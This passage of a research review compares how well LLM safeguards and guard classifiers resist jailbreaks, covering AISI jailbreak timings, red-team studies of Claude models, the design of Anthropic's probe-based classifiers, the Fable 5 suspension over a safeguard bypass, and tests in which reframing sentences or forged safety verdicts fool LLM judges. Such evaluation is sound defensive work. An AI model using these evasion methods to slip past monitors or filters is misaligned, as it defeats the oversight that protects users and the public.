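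Extra training failed much as it had for malware detectors, because the adaptive attackers found attacks unlike those the developers had prepared in advance. *The Attacker Moves Second* points out that adversarial training made image classifiers meaningfully robust only when it generated new attacks throughout training, and then only against attacks similar to those.

People remained better attackers than software. In a selected group of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. But the comparison favours people, because a scenario counted as a human success if any one participant succeeded.

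The researchers gave their attackers plenty of computing power to find out whether each defence could be broken at all. A developer therefore can't tell from a 95% success rate how much work an attack would take.

### How long a jailbreak takes

AISI measures that work by recording how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. By December 2025 they had found one for every system whose safeguards they had tested. Two tests of requests for help with biological misuse, carried out six months apart, show how much the effort can vary. In the first, an expert needed about ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known technique. The second, on a newer system, took more than seven hours and required a new technique.

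The newer system's model may not itself have been much harder to jailbreak. AISI attributes the progress partly to better refusal training, but also to monitoring systems such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and to faster fixes for known jailbreaks. The comparison also covers only two systems and one of the best-defended subjects. In a talk called *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI's Xander Davies describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. According to AISI, the model answers some forbidden requests without a jailbreak.

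AISI has continued to find universal jailbreaks in 2026. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports one that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied for the test. It took about six hours of work, according to the news site Digital Today. According to the security company Penligent's summary of OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing up to the launch. The testers developed some within hours, but they had extensive inside access that an ordinary attacker would lack.

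These times don't form a clear trend because the subjects and the testers' access differed, but they show that several hours of expert work could still defeat a leading model's safeguards in 2026. The time needed to defeat safeguards is more useful than a success rate to a defender who wants to know which attackers to worry about, but few studies of narrow classifiers report anything similar.

### The same attacks on three Claude models

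Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, compared three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests in ten broad categories. Franco tested Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 first and added Fable 5.1 some months later. All three faced two kinds of attack. In the tree search, an attacking model wrote several versions of a request, read the replies and developed the most promising ones. In one-shot persuasion, it reframed the request once, without feedback.

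| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Both attacks combined | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Static disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |

Each rate is a share of all attempts, and a whole tree search on one request counts as one attempt. The static disguises were fixed changes, such as encoding the request or putting it in a standard role-play. They almost never worked, despite nearly 47,000 attempts on each of the first two models.

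Most successful tree searches succeeded in the first or second step, whereas success in the benchmark by Jain and colleagues kept rising for 15 rounds. These results are compatible because one step of the tree search already includes several rewritten requests, and persuading a model to discuss a harmful subject is a different task from making it break a rule during a job.

#### Who counted the successes

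An automatic scorer first flagged the answers that seemed harmful. Five leading models from different companies then judged each flagged answer, and Franco counted a jailbreak only if at least four agreed. The study's first version, *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), used three judges and a majority vote. One of those judges had voted yes on nearly everything, so one more vote was enough to count an answer as a jailbreak.

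The five new judges varied in strictness. Gemini 3.8 Flash confirmed 20.0% of the flagged answers and GPT-6 Astra Pro confirmed 66.5%. Fable 5 ranked as the most robust model however many votes the rule required. The order of the other two depended on the rule, with Opus 4.8 doing worse than Fable 5.1 when one or two votes were enough. The judges did not review answers that the first scorer had missed, so the true rates may be higher.

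Franco read a sample of the answers from Fable 5.1 that all five judges had confirmed. About a fifth began with a refusal, a warning or an educational remark, and most of those then supplied what the attacker wanted. A check for refusal phrases alone would have counted many of these answers as safe.

#### Why the attacking model matters

In the first round, Franco used an open model with its refusals removed to attack Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. In the second, he used a newer one to attack Fable 5.1, so the higher rates for Fable 5.1 could partly reflect a better attacking model.

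Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have raised all the rates by similar amounts, but the gap between the two Fable models was far larger for persuasion than for tree search. This is not conclusive, because persuasion is a one-shot attack that gives the attacker no chance to correct a weak first draft, so a better writer might improve it much more than tree search. Franco's stronger argument is that a better attacker should not make a model look safer, yet the success rate of tree search on child safety fell from 10.2% for Fable 5 to 5.5% for Fable 5.1. Testing Fable 5 again with the newer attacker would settle the question, but Franco had not done so.

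#### What the comparison can't show about Fable's classifiers

Franco compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.8, a different model with different training, so the comparison doesn't show how much guard classifiers contributed to Fable 5's low rate. Anthropic released these classifiers with Fable 5 to block dangerous cybersecurity uses. According to Anthropic's system card, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has additional safeguards in high-risk subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. Running the same attacks on both would show how much those safeguards contribute.

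It is also unclear which safeguards were active. Franco reached the models through a third-party gateway and did not try to reproduce the filters and monitoring of a finished product. SecurityWeek reports that Fable 5 automatically routes sensitive requests to Opus 4.8. If that happened during the tests, some answers recorded for Fable may have come from Opus.

On cybersecurity requests, the combined success rate was 9.24% for Opus 4.8, 0.28% for Fable 5 and 1.17% for Fable 5.1. Classifiers could have contributed to this pattern, but better refusal training could also have produced it. Classifiers are unlikely to explain the overall gap between the two Fable models, since *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) says that Fable 5.1 has them too.

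Empty replies complicate the comparison further. Fable 5 returned text in only 56.1% of attempts, compared with 91.0% for Opus 4.8 and 76.4% for Fable 5.1. Franco treats an empty reply as the model declining to answer, but a classifier or a technical fault could also have caused it. Among attempts that got a reply, tree search succeeded 9.7% of the time against Fable 5 and 10.1% against Opus 4.8, so nearly all of Fable 5's advantage disappeared. Fable 5 kept its advantage against persuasion, which succeeded 0.7% of the time, compared with 3.1% against Opus 4.8.

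An empty reply contains no harmful answer, so the rates for all attempts better measure how often these attacks succeed. The rates for answered attempts help explain those results. Neither set of rates measures how often Fable 5 would also leave harmless questions unanswered, which users would need to know before calling it the better model.

### Whether more capable models are more robust

AISI found little sign that more capable models are more robust to attack, although they might be expected to recognise disguised requests more easily. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with how often attacks from a public competition succeeded against them. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). AISI concluded that how well safeguards work depends mostly on how much effort a developer puts into building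 and testing them.

Results from 2026 support this view. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four models for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs differed more than a hundredfold, although all four models were among the most advanced of their time. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, but it broke both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. AISI's results for GPT-5.6 show that a model can pass such a test and still fail against experts with more access.

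A newer version of a model can also be less robust than the one it replaces. In Franco's tests, Fable 5.1 did worse than Fable 5 overall but better on child safety. Each model was weakest on a different subject. Attacks succeeded 45.6% of the time against Fable 5.1 on psychological manipulation, 26.7% against Opus 4.8 on phishing and ransomware, and 21.7% against Fable 5 on misinformation.

Developers have made much clearer progress against known attacks. 0DIN's *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11* reports that the number of jailbreaks from its catalogue that still worked on Anthropic's models fell from 130 for Opus 4.7 to 91 for Opus 4.8 and 11 for Fable 5, though 0DIN lost access to Fable 5 before it had finished testing. A new model may resist these attacks partly because its developer has already seen them.

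OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra have the same problem. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But according to OpenAI's system card, attacking models wrote the fixed set of jailbreaks specifically to defeat earlier GPT models. Older models should therefore do badly on that set, which exaggerates the improvement. To check whether Astra was also robust to unfamiliar attacks, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used in training.

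OpenAI also tested Astra against adaptive attackers that could continue a conversation and change their approach. OpenAI reports an improvement over earlier models, even though these attackers were quite different from those used in training. It ran these jailbreak tests without the classifiers that protect the finished product, so the results are better evidence about the general model itself than most of AISI's results.

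Astra also resisted prompt injection better than GPT-5.6 Sol. The company Gray Swan tested it on 1,810 attacks collected from public competitions. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated attack success rate was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The test used a version of Astra with safeguards switched on. The attacks were not written for Astra, so an attacker who adapted to it might succeed more often.

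Astra is more capable and more robust than its predecessor, but OpenAI credits the gain in robustness to new training methods aimed at jailbreaks. Greater capability can even create new weaknesses if the rest of the product is less capable. AISI gives the example of an attacker and a model conversing in a language or code that a weaker monitoring system can't read.

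## Narrow classifiers that guard general models

When a guard classifier protects a general model, attackers have to find wording that the model will answer and the guard will let through. Anthropic calls its guards Constitutional Classifiers because it trains them on a "constitution", a set of written rules about what to block and what to allow. The main published tests cover requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

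### One exchange through the 2026 system

Suppose a user asks Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model behind the 2026 guard, a question about chemistry. As the model reads the question and writes its reply, it computes a set of internal numbers, called activations, for each token (a word or part of a word). The guard's first stage is a linear probe, which multiplies these activations by learned weights and adds up the results:

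*z* = *W* · *ψ* + *b*

Here *ψ* stands for the activations, and training sets the weights *W* and the constant *b*. The score *z* is a log-odds, like the total in a naive Bayes spam filter, so a positive score means the exchange is more likely harmful than harmless. The probe averages its scores over recent tokens, so one odd word is unlikely to raise an alarm.

The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already computed the activations. Anthropic estimates that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 calculations per token. A separate guard with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion.

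If the probe's score stays below a threshold, the user simply gets the reply. If not, the system passes the exchange to a second classifier, which Anthropic made by fine-tuning Claude Haiku 4.5, a small general model. This classifier reads the question together with the reply so far. The system then combines the two scores:

*z*_final = 0.55 × *z*_probe + 0.45 × *z*_classifier

Suppose the system blocks any exchange with a final score above zero. If the probe gives a student's question 1.0 and the classifier gives it −3.0, the final score is −0.8 and the reply continues. If the probe gives it 2.0 and the classifier gives it −1.0, the final score is 0.65 and the system blocks the exchange, although the classifier alone would have allowed it. An attacker who fools only the classifier can therefore still fail.

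Combining the scores helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. Anthropic compared them on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get help with weapons. The probe's scores agreed less with the classifier's than two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Combining the probe with a text classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two text classifiers. The test was static because Anthropic had collected the attacks beforehand. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific questions than the text classifiers did.

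The probe has to score every token, but each training label describes a whole exchange. Two conversations may begin with the same harmless question and only one turn harmful later. If every token counted equally in training, the probe would learn to score the shared beginning as 50% likely to be harmful. Anthropic therefore gave the most weight to the tokens that the probe scored as most harmful. The probe can then score the beginning as harmless without a penalty, while a confident false alarm incurs a large one.

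This guard is narrow in its task and output, but not in its input or training. Its second stage started as a general model, and its first stage depends on the activations of another general model. A good result for this system is therefore little evidence that small models trained only on security data would do well.

### What changed from the 2025 version

The 2025 version used one classifier for prompts and another for replies, and it cut the jailbreak success rate in Anthropic's tests from 86% to 4.4%. It required about 23% more compute and refused 0.38% of real traffic, which limited its practical use.

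Separating the two classifiers also created a weakness. Testers later found attacks in which the prompt and the reply each looked harmless when read alone. Such attacks can make the model's answers worse. When Anthropic applied two of them to difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. The difference worried Anthropic because it suggests that attackers could find versions that do less damage to the answers.

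Anthropic tried three replacements and paid outside testers up to $35,000 for successful attacks. The testers had to find one technique that would get answers to eight forbidden questions. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. A technique that worked on at least six of the eight questions was a "high-risk vulnerability".

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Per 100,000 attempts | Added computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Real traffic refused |
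|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt for comparison | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both sides | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small text classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| 2026 system: probe, then a text classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the 2026 system. The one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find, and no technique worked on all eight questions.

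There is strong evidence that the newer system adds less computing and refuses less traffic. In its announcement, Anthropic puts the added computing at about 1%, which fits the table, since 3.5% of the earlier 23% is 0.8%. The refusal rate comes from a month of real traffic that the system scored in the background. That rate includes any genuine attacks, so the false positive rate on harmless traffic can't be much above 0.05%. However, the refusal rate has improved less since 2025 than a comparison with the original 0.38% suggests, because the rebuilt 2025 design refused only 0.073%.

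The evidence for greater robustness is weaker, because one vulnerability is too few to rank the systems reliably. If the 2026 system were as easy to break as the two text classifiers before it, and attempts were independent, testers would still find at most one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts about 48% of the time. If it were as easy to break as the 2025 design, they would do so about 12% of the time. The tests also differed. Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards partway through, and the systems guarded different Claude models. Anthropic thinks the choice of model matters little, because its earlier research found that robustness depends mainly on the classifier.

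A reward programme can also miss attacks that better-equipped testers find. No participant in the programme found a universal jailbreak for the pair of text classifiers, but outside experts did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The UK's AI Security Institute later reported universal jailbreaks against deployed classifiers.

These results look far better than those for the four filters in *The Attacker Moves Second*, three of which failed against more than 90% of adaptive attacks, but the two tests measured different things. In that paper, an automated attacker saw each filter's confidence score and had to succeed in one scenario at a time, while Anthropic's testers needed a single technique that worked on six questions. Anthropic's system may well be much more robust, but these results don't show by how much.

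Anthropic also found that software bugs around a classifier could act as jailbreaks, however good the classifier was.

### The safety margin

Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, has guard classifiers for cybersecurity and biology. Many requests in these subjects could come from either an attacker or a defender. Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four classes:

| Class | Example | Intended treatment |
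|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Developing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a company's defences by breaking in | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other available tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, or installing security updates | Allow, with some false alarms |

Professionals break into systems with permission every day, and a classifier often can't tell from a request whether the user has permission. Anthropic therefore blocks the whole second class until it has better ways to identify legitimate users.

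Anthropic calls the blocked part of the lower two classes the safety margin. It works like a lower alarm threshold on a malware detector. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100 and gives a clearly harmful request 90, an ambiguous one 60 and a probably harmless one 40. Suppose also that an attacker has found wording that lowers any score by 25 points.

| Request | Original score | Reworded score | Reworded request, blocking from 50 | Reworded request, blocking from 30 |
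|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly harmful | 90 | 65 | Blocked | Blocked |
| Ambiguous | 60 | 35 | Gets through | Blocked |
| Probably harmless | 40 | 15 | Gets through | Gets through |

With the wider margin, the attacker gains only an answer that was probably harmless anyway. But the classifier also blocks the probably harmless request when an honest user sends it in its original wording. A stronger attack, with wording that lowered scores by 65 points, would still get all three requests through.

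Anthropic gave Fable 5 a wider margin than any earlier model. At launch, it reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, usually causing a less capable model to answer instead. As The Hacker News (2026) points out, this figure includes correct blocks, so it is an upper limit on the disruption to honest users. It isn't comparable with the 0.05% for the earlier system, because a session can contain many requests and the classifiers cover different subjects. Still, the 0.05% figure shouldn't be used to describe how often Fable 5's safeguards disrupt honest users.

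The margin also made the model hard to evaluate. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, several independent organisations could not fully test Fable 5 because it refused some prompts or passed them to Claude Opus 4.8. On one programming benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%.

Fable 5 launched with almost every biology request blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution, producing new training data and retraining the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the update reduced biology fallbacks by about 85%. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally blocks harmful and dual-use research requests, but the announcement gives no attack success rate for either version, so readers can't tell whether the update made the classifier less robust.

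### The suspension of Fable 5

Before launch, an outside partner tried 30 public jailbreak techniques on Fable 5. According to The Hacker News, the model complied with none of the harmful cybersecurity requests. This was a static test, because the techniques were already known and each request was a single message.

Soon after the launch, researchers at Amazon reported a way around the safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the researchers' method got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of the report and on 12 June imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version of the same model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

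Anthropic then trained a new classifier aimed at the reported behaviour. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that the answers in the remaining cases may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

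The new classifier was ready within 18 days of the suspension, one of the few public figures for how long it takes to repair a guard. Part of that time was spent reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon, so the training may have been much quicker. The 99% figure covers only one known technique, and Anthropic gives no figure for related ones. Malware detectors often did well against the attack their developers had trained them on but then failed against a different one.

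Anthropic reports that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extremely strong.

### What counts as a jailbreak

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic disputed that the Amazon report justified a recall. It argued that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, so withdrawing models over them would halt almost all new releases. It said thousands of hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak. It later added that many less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code.

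Katie Moussouris, an outside expert who heads Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's request and agreed. Willison (2026) quotes an article in The Atlantic in which she describes the result as "the model working as intended" for cyberdefence. She said Anthropic was not paying her.

The technique was still a successful evasion by the standard used for malware detectors, because a malware researcher would count it even if other tools could do the same harm. Anthropic instead asks how much the attacker gained. It accepts that the technique gave access to a behaviour that the safeguards normally block, and calls that behaviour a borderline case of routine defensive work. That description fits the discovery of simple flaws better than it fits the exploit code, because Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk.

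In a second dispute, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its release and published screenshots as evidence. In SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, an Anthropic spokesperson replied that nearly all language models can be persuaded to continue after refusing, and that exploiting this familiar weakness does not disable the separate classifiers. Anthropic also said that some of the published answers came from another model and that the rest contained only public information.

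If Anthropic is right, both accounts could be accurate, because Pliny got past the general model's refusals but the classifiers had nothing dangerous to stop. Outsiders can't easily check this, since Anthropic decides what its classifiers should block and has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Scores run from 0 to 4 and depend on how much ability a jailbreak adds, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily they can find it. If the jailbreak adds nothing to what existing tools offer, the score is 0 regardless of the other factors. One of Anthropic's examples is a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw. That jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, before other tools could find the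 flaw, but would score 0 today.

This scale helps a government decide how urgently to act, but it does not measure a classifier's robustness. The same evasion can become less severe just because other models improve.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, describes the same arrangement, with strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology on Fable 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes these stricter safeguards as the only difference between the two models. Organisations doing legitimate work in these fields can apply for access to Mythos. Checking who these users are gives Anthropic information that no classifier can get from the text of a request, and lets it spare them false alarms without weakening the safeguards for everyone else.

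### Public guard classifiers

Developers can also use public guard classifiers, but these have done much worse in tests. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* tested ten of them. The best overall classified 91% of prompts from public benchmarks correctly, but only 33.8% of new ones. Developers often train classifiers on public prompts or similar ones, so a high benchmark score may partly reflect memorization.

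In a separate test of 15 public guard models, a single adversarial token made them misclassify text 44.5% of the time on average. Guard models process words in context, unlike a naive Bayes spam filter, yet one token could still outweigh the rest of a text. Because 44.5% is an average, some of the models may have resisted well.

The two tests reveal different weaknesses. The first showed poor performance on unfamiliar prompts, which can occur even when nobody is targeting the guard. The second showed that a tiny change could reverse the guard's classification. More varied training data might help with the first problem without solving the second.

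### When the guard understands less than the model

A guard usually has to be much smaller than the model it protects, because a large guard would make every reply slow and expensive. The model may therefore be able to interpret text that the guard can't. Attackers can use that gap if the guard lets such text through, but blocking all of it would also block honest people who write in a rare language.

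Anthropic's 2026 system reduces this problem in two ways. Its second classifier reads the reply as well as the prompt, and Anthropic found that many disguised requests become recognisable once the model starts to answer. The probe uses the model's own activations, which can capture information in the text that a smaller model would miss. Both methods can still fail. The probe may not have learned to recognise some signs of harm in the activations, and the user may already have received part of a reply by the time it reveals the problem.

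### A theorem about weaker filters

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that for any source of varied, harmless prompts, there is a language model, and a source of harmful prompts for it, such that no filter running significantly faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the harmless ones. The filter may learn from the model's answers during training but has no access to the model's internals.

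The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that someone can create quickly but that nobody can solve without a long calculation, even with many computers working in parallel. A well-known design uses a number *n*, the product of two secret primes *p* and *q*. The solution is the remainder when *r*^(2^*t*) is divided by *n*, written

*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*

Someone who knows only *n* has to start with *r* and square it *t* times, one step after another. Someone who knows the primes can first reduce the exponent:

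*e* = 2^*t* mod (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1)

and then calculate *r*^*e* mod *n*, which gives the same answer.

With *p* = 7, *q* = 11, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10, *n* is 77 and *e* is 1,024 mod 60, or 4. The creator only has to compute 2⁴ = 16, while the solver has to square ten times to get the same answer. If *t* were a billion, the solver would need a billion squarings, but the creator's calculation would still be short. The proof hides the harmful instruction in such a puzzle, which the model has time to solve but the faster filter doesn't.

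Cryptographers believe that time-lock puzzles exist but have not proved it. A quantum computer could break the design above, though newer designs may resist one. The conference version of the paper, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), also assumes that one-way functions exist and uses them to make the puzzles look random. These functions are easy to calculate but hard to reverse.

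The theorem shows that such prompts exist for a model that Ball and colleagues constructed to solve the puzzle and follow the hidden instruction, not for every model. In the 2025 version, they accept that this model's behaviour may be contrived, but respond that flaws in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them. They cite the theft of more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum network in 2016. They also argue that an outside filter ought to work for any model, so one counterexample rules out a general guarantee. This is a good reason not to promise perfect filtering, but we can't infer from it how often a real filter will fail or how much work an attack on it would take.

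The result also depends on the filter's speed and access, not on whether it is narrow. An LLM judge has the same limit if it runs much faster than the model it guards. The theorem does not apply to Anthropic's probe because the probe reads the guarded model's activations, but this does not prove that the probe is secure. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety requires access to a model's internals, and that government auditors should have this access too.

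A second theorem covers filters that check a model's replies. It applies even to filters that run longer than the model, but it assumes that harm is hard to judge from the text. Ball and colleagues give the example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain customers. They acknowledge that an output filter is easy to build if harm is easy to recognise in a reply.

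## Narrow and general models tested on the same task

Most of the evidence so far comes from separate tests, with different items, attackers and thresholds. A few studies remove some of those differences by testing narrow classifiers and LLM judges on the same items.

### Eight systems and four tasks

The most direct comparison is *Same Attack, Different Judge* (October 2026), in which Li and colleagues tested eight systems. Five are LLM judges: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, and three versions of GLM, a family of open models. Two are Meta's purpose-built classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and Prompt Guard 2. The eighth is Jev, which returns only probabilities but can do so for any question its customer sets.

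In input moderation, the systems decided whether to let a user's request through to a chatbot. In injection detection, they looked for hidden instructions in the results an AI agent gets from its tools. In routing, they chose between finishing the user's task and doing what an attacker wanted. In phishing detection, they labelled emails as phishing or legitimate. Li and colleagues call phishing detection a judgement-based task because a judge has to weigh the sender, links, urgency and tone together. They call the other tasks rule-based because a judge only has to match the text against a listed hazard or instruction.

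Each condition had 100 cases, and all systems tested on a task received the same cases. Jev and the LLM judges also answered the same questions and used the same thresholds to turn probabilities into decisions. The table shows the results before any attack.

| System | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Injections caught | Phishing caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 79% | 27% | 97% | 62% |
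| GPT-6 Astra | 79% | 15% | 95% | 64% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81% | 17% | 97% | 61% |
| GLM-5.3 | 88% | 12% | 98% | 79% |
| GLM-5.2 | 81% | 9% | 98% | 77% |
| GLM-5.1 | 89% | 12% | 98% | 81% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Not tested | Not tested | 30% | 52% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | Not tested | Not tested | 64% | Not tested |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller version | Not tested | Not tested | 11% | Not tested |

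The harmless requests came from a set of requests that resemble harmful ones, so the systems would probably flag fewer harmless requests in ordinary traffic. On the injection and phishing tasks, Jev and the LLM judges raised almost no false alarms, while Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 9% of the harmless tool results and 10% of the legitimate emails.

Meta built Prompt Guard 2 to detect injections, but it did much worse at this than the LLM judges. At the threshold the other systems used, it would have detected none. Even after Li and colleagues lowered its threshold until it flagged 4% to 5% of harmless cases, its larger version missed more than a third of the injections.

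In the routing task, no system chose the attacker's action more than 1% of the time, so the task does little to separate them.

Li and colleagues also sent the unaltered cases again to see how often each system changed its decision. In input moderation, Jev changed its decision 1% of the time, and the LLM judges changed theirs 4.8% to 8.6% of the time. An attack success rate of 5% against an LLM judge may therefore be just random variation.

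### Harmful requests

Li and colleagues tried 50 attacks of 13 kinds, though not every attack suited every task. The strongest attack against input moderation added a sentence that changed the request from asking for instructions to asking for a general explanation of why someone might want to do such a thing. The next table shows how often this attack succeeded on requests that each system had flagged before the sentence was added. The last column is the clean detection rate multiplied by the share of attacks that failed.

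| System | Attack success rate | Approximate detection under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 9% | 72% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56% | 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54% | 37% |
| GLM-5.3 | 25% | 66% |
| GLM-5.2 | 28% | 58% |
| GLM-5.1 | 15% | 76% |

Jev had the lowest attack success rate, and its advantage over the two GPT judges is too large to be due to chance. But GLM-5.1 still caught slightly more harmful requests than Jev under this attack, because it had caught more before the attack. GLM-5.1 also raised fewer than half as many false alarms as Jev.

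That ranking depends on the exact wording of the added sentence. Li and colleagues also tested its two parts separately. Neither part alone worked against Jev, but one succeeded against GLM-5.1 32% of the time. With that part alone, GLM-5.1 would catch about 61% of the harmful requests and Jev would still catch its original 79%.

An explanation of why people commit a crime may do little harm, so an LLM judge that let one of these messages through may have answered its questions correctly. Jev seems to have scored the harmful request inside the message, while the LLM judges scored the answer that the message asked for. Li and colleagues did not record what a chatbot wrote in reply, which they would have needed to find out which was right.

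Jev's strictness may also explain part of its robustness. At the same thresholds, it flagged 27% of the harmless requests, compared with 9% to 17% for the LLM judges, so the attack success rates are not strictly comparable.

Li and colleagues warn that Jev's margin was small. One of its questions is how severe the harm would be, on a scale from 0 to 3, and a score of 2 helps trigger a block. Jev's average score for the harmful requests was 2.53, and the part of the sentence that worked best on the LLM judges lowered it to 2.23. A slightly different threshold or sentence could have removed Jev's advantage.

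Under the full attack, seven of the 79 requests that Jev had flagged got through, and another 12 dropped from a block to a review. Jev's confidence in its severity score was low for all seven that got through, so an operator who sends uncertain cases to a human reviewer would have caught them. The LLM judges had no equivalent signal in this test because the service Li and colleagues used to access them did not supply the models' internal probabilities. The judges had to write a probability into their answers instead, and Li and colleagues think this may understate the judges' robustness.

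One apparent advantage for Jev came from a mistake in preparing the test. When Li and colleagues first translated the harmful requests into Chinese, attacks succeeded 8% of the time against Jev and 23% to 38% against the LLM judges. However, the translating model had silently refused to translate 43% of the requests. Once the researchers had proper translations of all 100, the success rates for Jev and the LLM judges all fell between 8% and 14%, too close to distinguish them.

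### Phishing emails

In the phishing task, the most successful attack added one sentence claiming that the email was not a real attack. Llama Guard 3 then missed 62% of the phishing it had caught before, while Jev missed none. The LLM judges missed between 0% and 28%.

Jev was weaker against attacks that added forged results from an earlier safety check. In input moderation, none of the eight forgeries got a request past Jev. In the phishing task, however, one forgery succeeded 19% of the time, another 24%, and the two combined 29%. Jev may rely more on a supplied verdict when the email itself contains no decisive cue, but the study included only one task of this type.

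| System and attack | Caught without an attack | Attack success rate | Approximate detection under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, false claim | 52% | 62% | 20% |
| Jev, false claim | 62% | 0% | 62% |
| Jev, combined forgery | 62% | 29% | 44% |
| GPT-6 Astra, combined forgery | 64% | 33% | 43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, combined forgery | 61% | 28% | 44% |
| GLM judges, combined forgery | 77–81% | 8–11% | 69–75% |

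Without an attack, the GLM judges caught more phishing than Jev, and the combined forgery widened their lead. Jev and the GPT judges ended up with nearly equal results. Jev's narrow output made the false claim harmless, but it gave Jev no clear advantage over a general model here.

The false claim had the opposite effect on Prompt Guard 2. When Li and colleagues tried a similar sentence in the injection task, the share of injections that the larger version caught rose from about two thirds to 100%. They suggest that a model trained to find injections treats any remark about the input as suspicious. The contrast between these two purpose-built classifiers from the same company is more consistent with their different training than with any general property of narrow models.

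### How much a hundred emails can show

With 100 emails, a detection rate of 62% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The attack success rates are based on fewer emails, because they cover only those a system caught before the attack. Jev's 29% comes from about 18 of 62 emails, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 18% to 40%. Under the combined forgery, Jev and GPT-6 Astra differed by only about one email.

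Under the false claim, Llama Guard 3 missed about 32 of the 52 emails it had caught, and Jev missed none of 62. That gap is far too large to be due to chance, but Jev's true failure rate could still be above zero. If the claim worked against Jev 5% of the time, a sample of 62 emails would still contain no failures about 4% of the time.

A more serious objection is that Meta trained Llama Guard 3 to label harmful content, not to detect phishing, and a polite request to confirm a password may contain nothing harmful. The model caught only about half of the phishing before anyone attacked it. Models trained specifically on phishing, such as Ahmed and Pourmoafi's version of DistilBERT, have caught nearly all the ordinary phishing in their own tests.

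Llama Guard 3's failure is therefore good evidence that being purpose-built does not make a classifier robust outside its purpose, but weak evidence about narrow classifiers doing the job they were designed for. Li and colleagues could not attack Llama Guard 3 on input moderation, the task closest to its purpose, because it does not answer the separate questions that test relied on. They also did not test a dedicated phishing detector.

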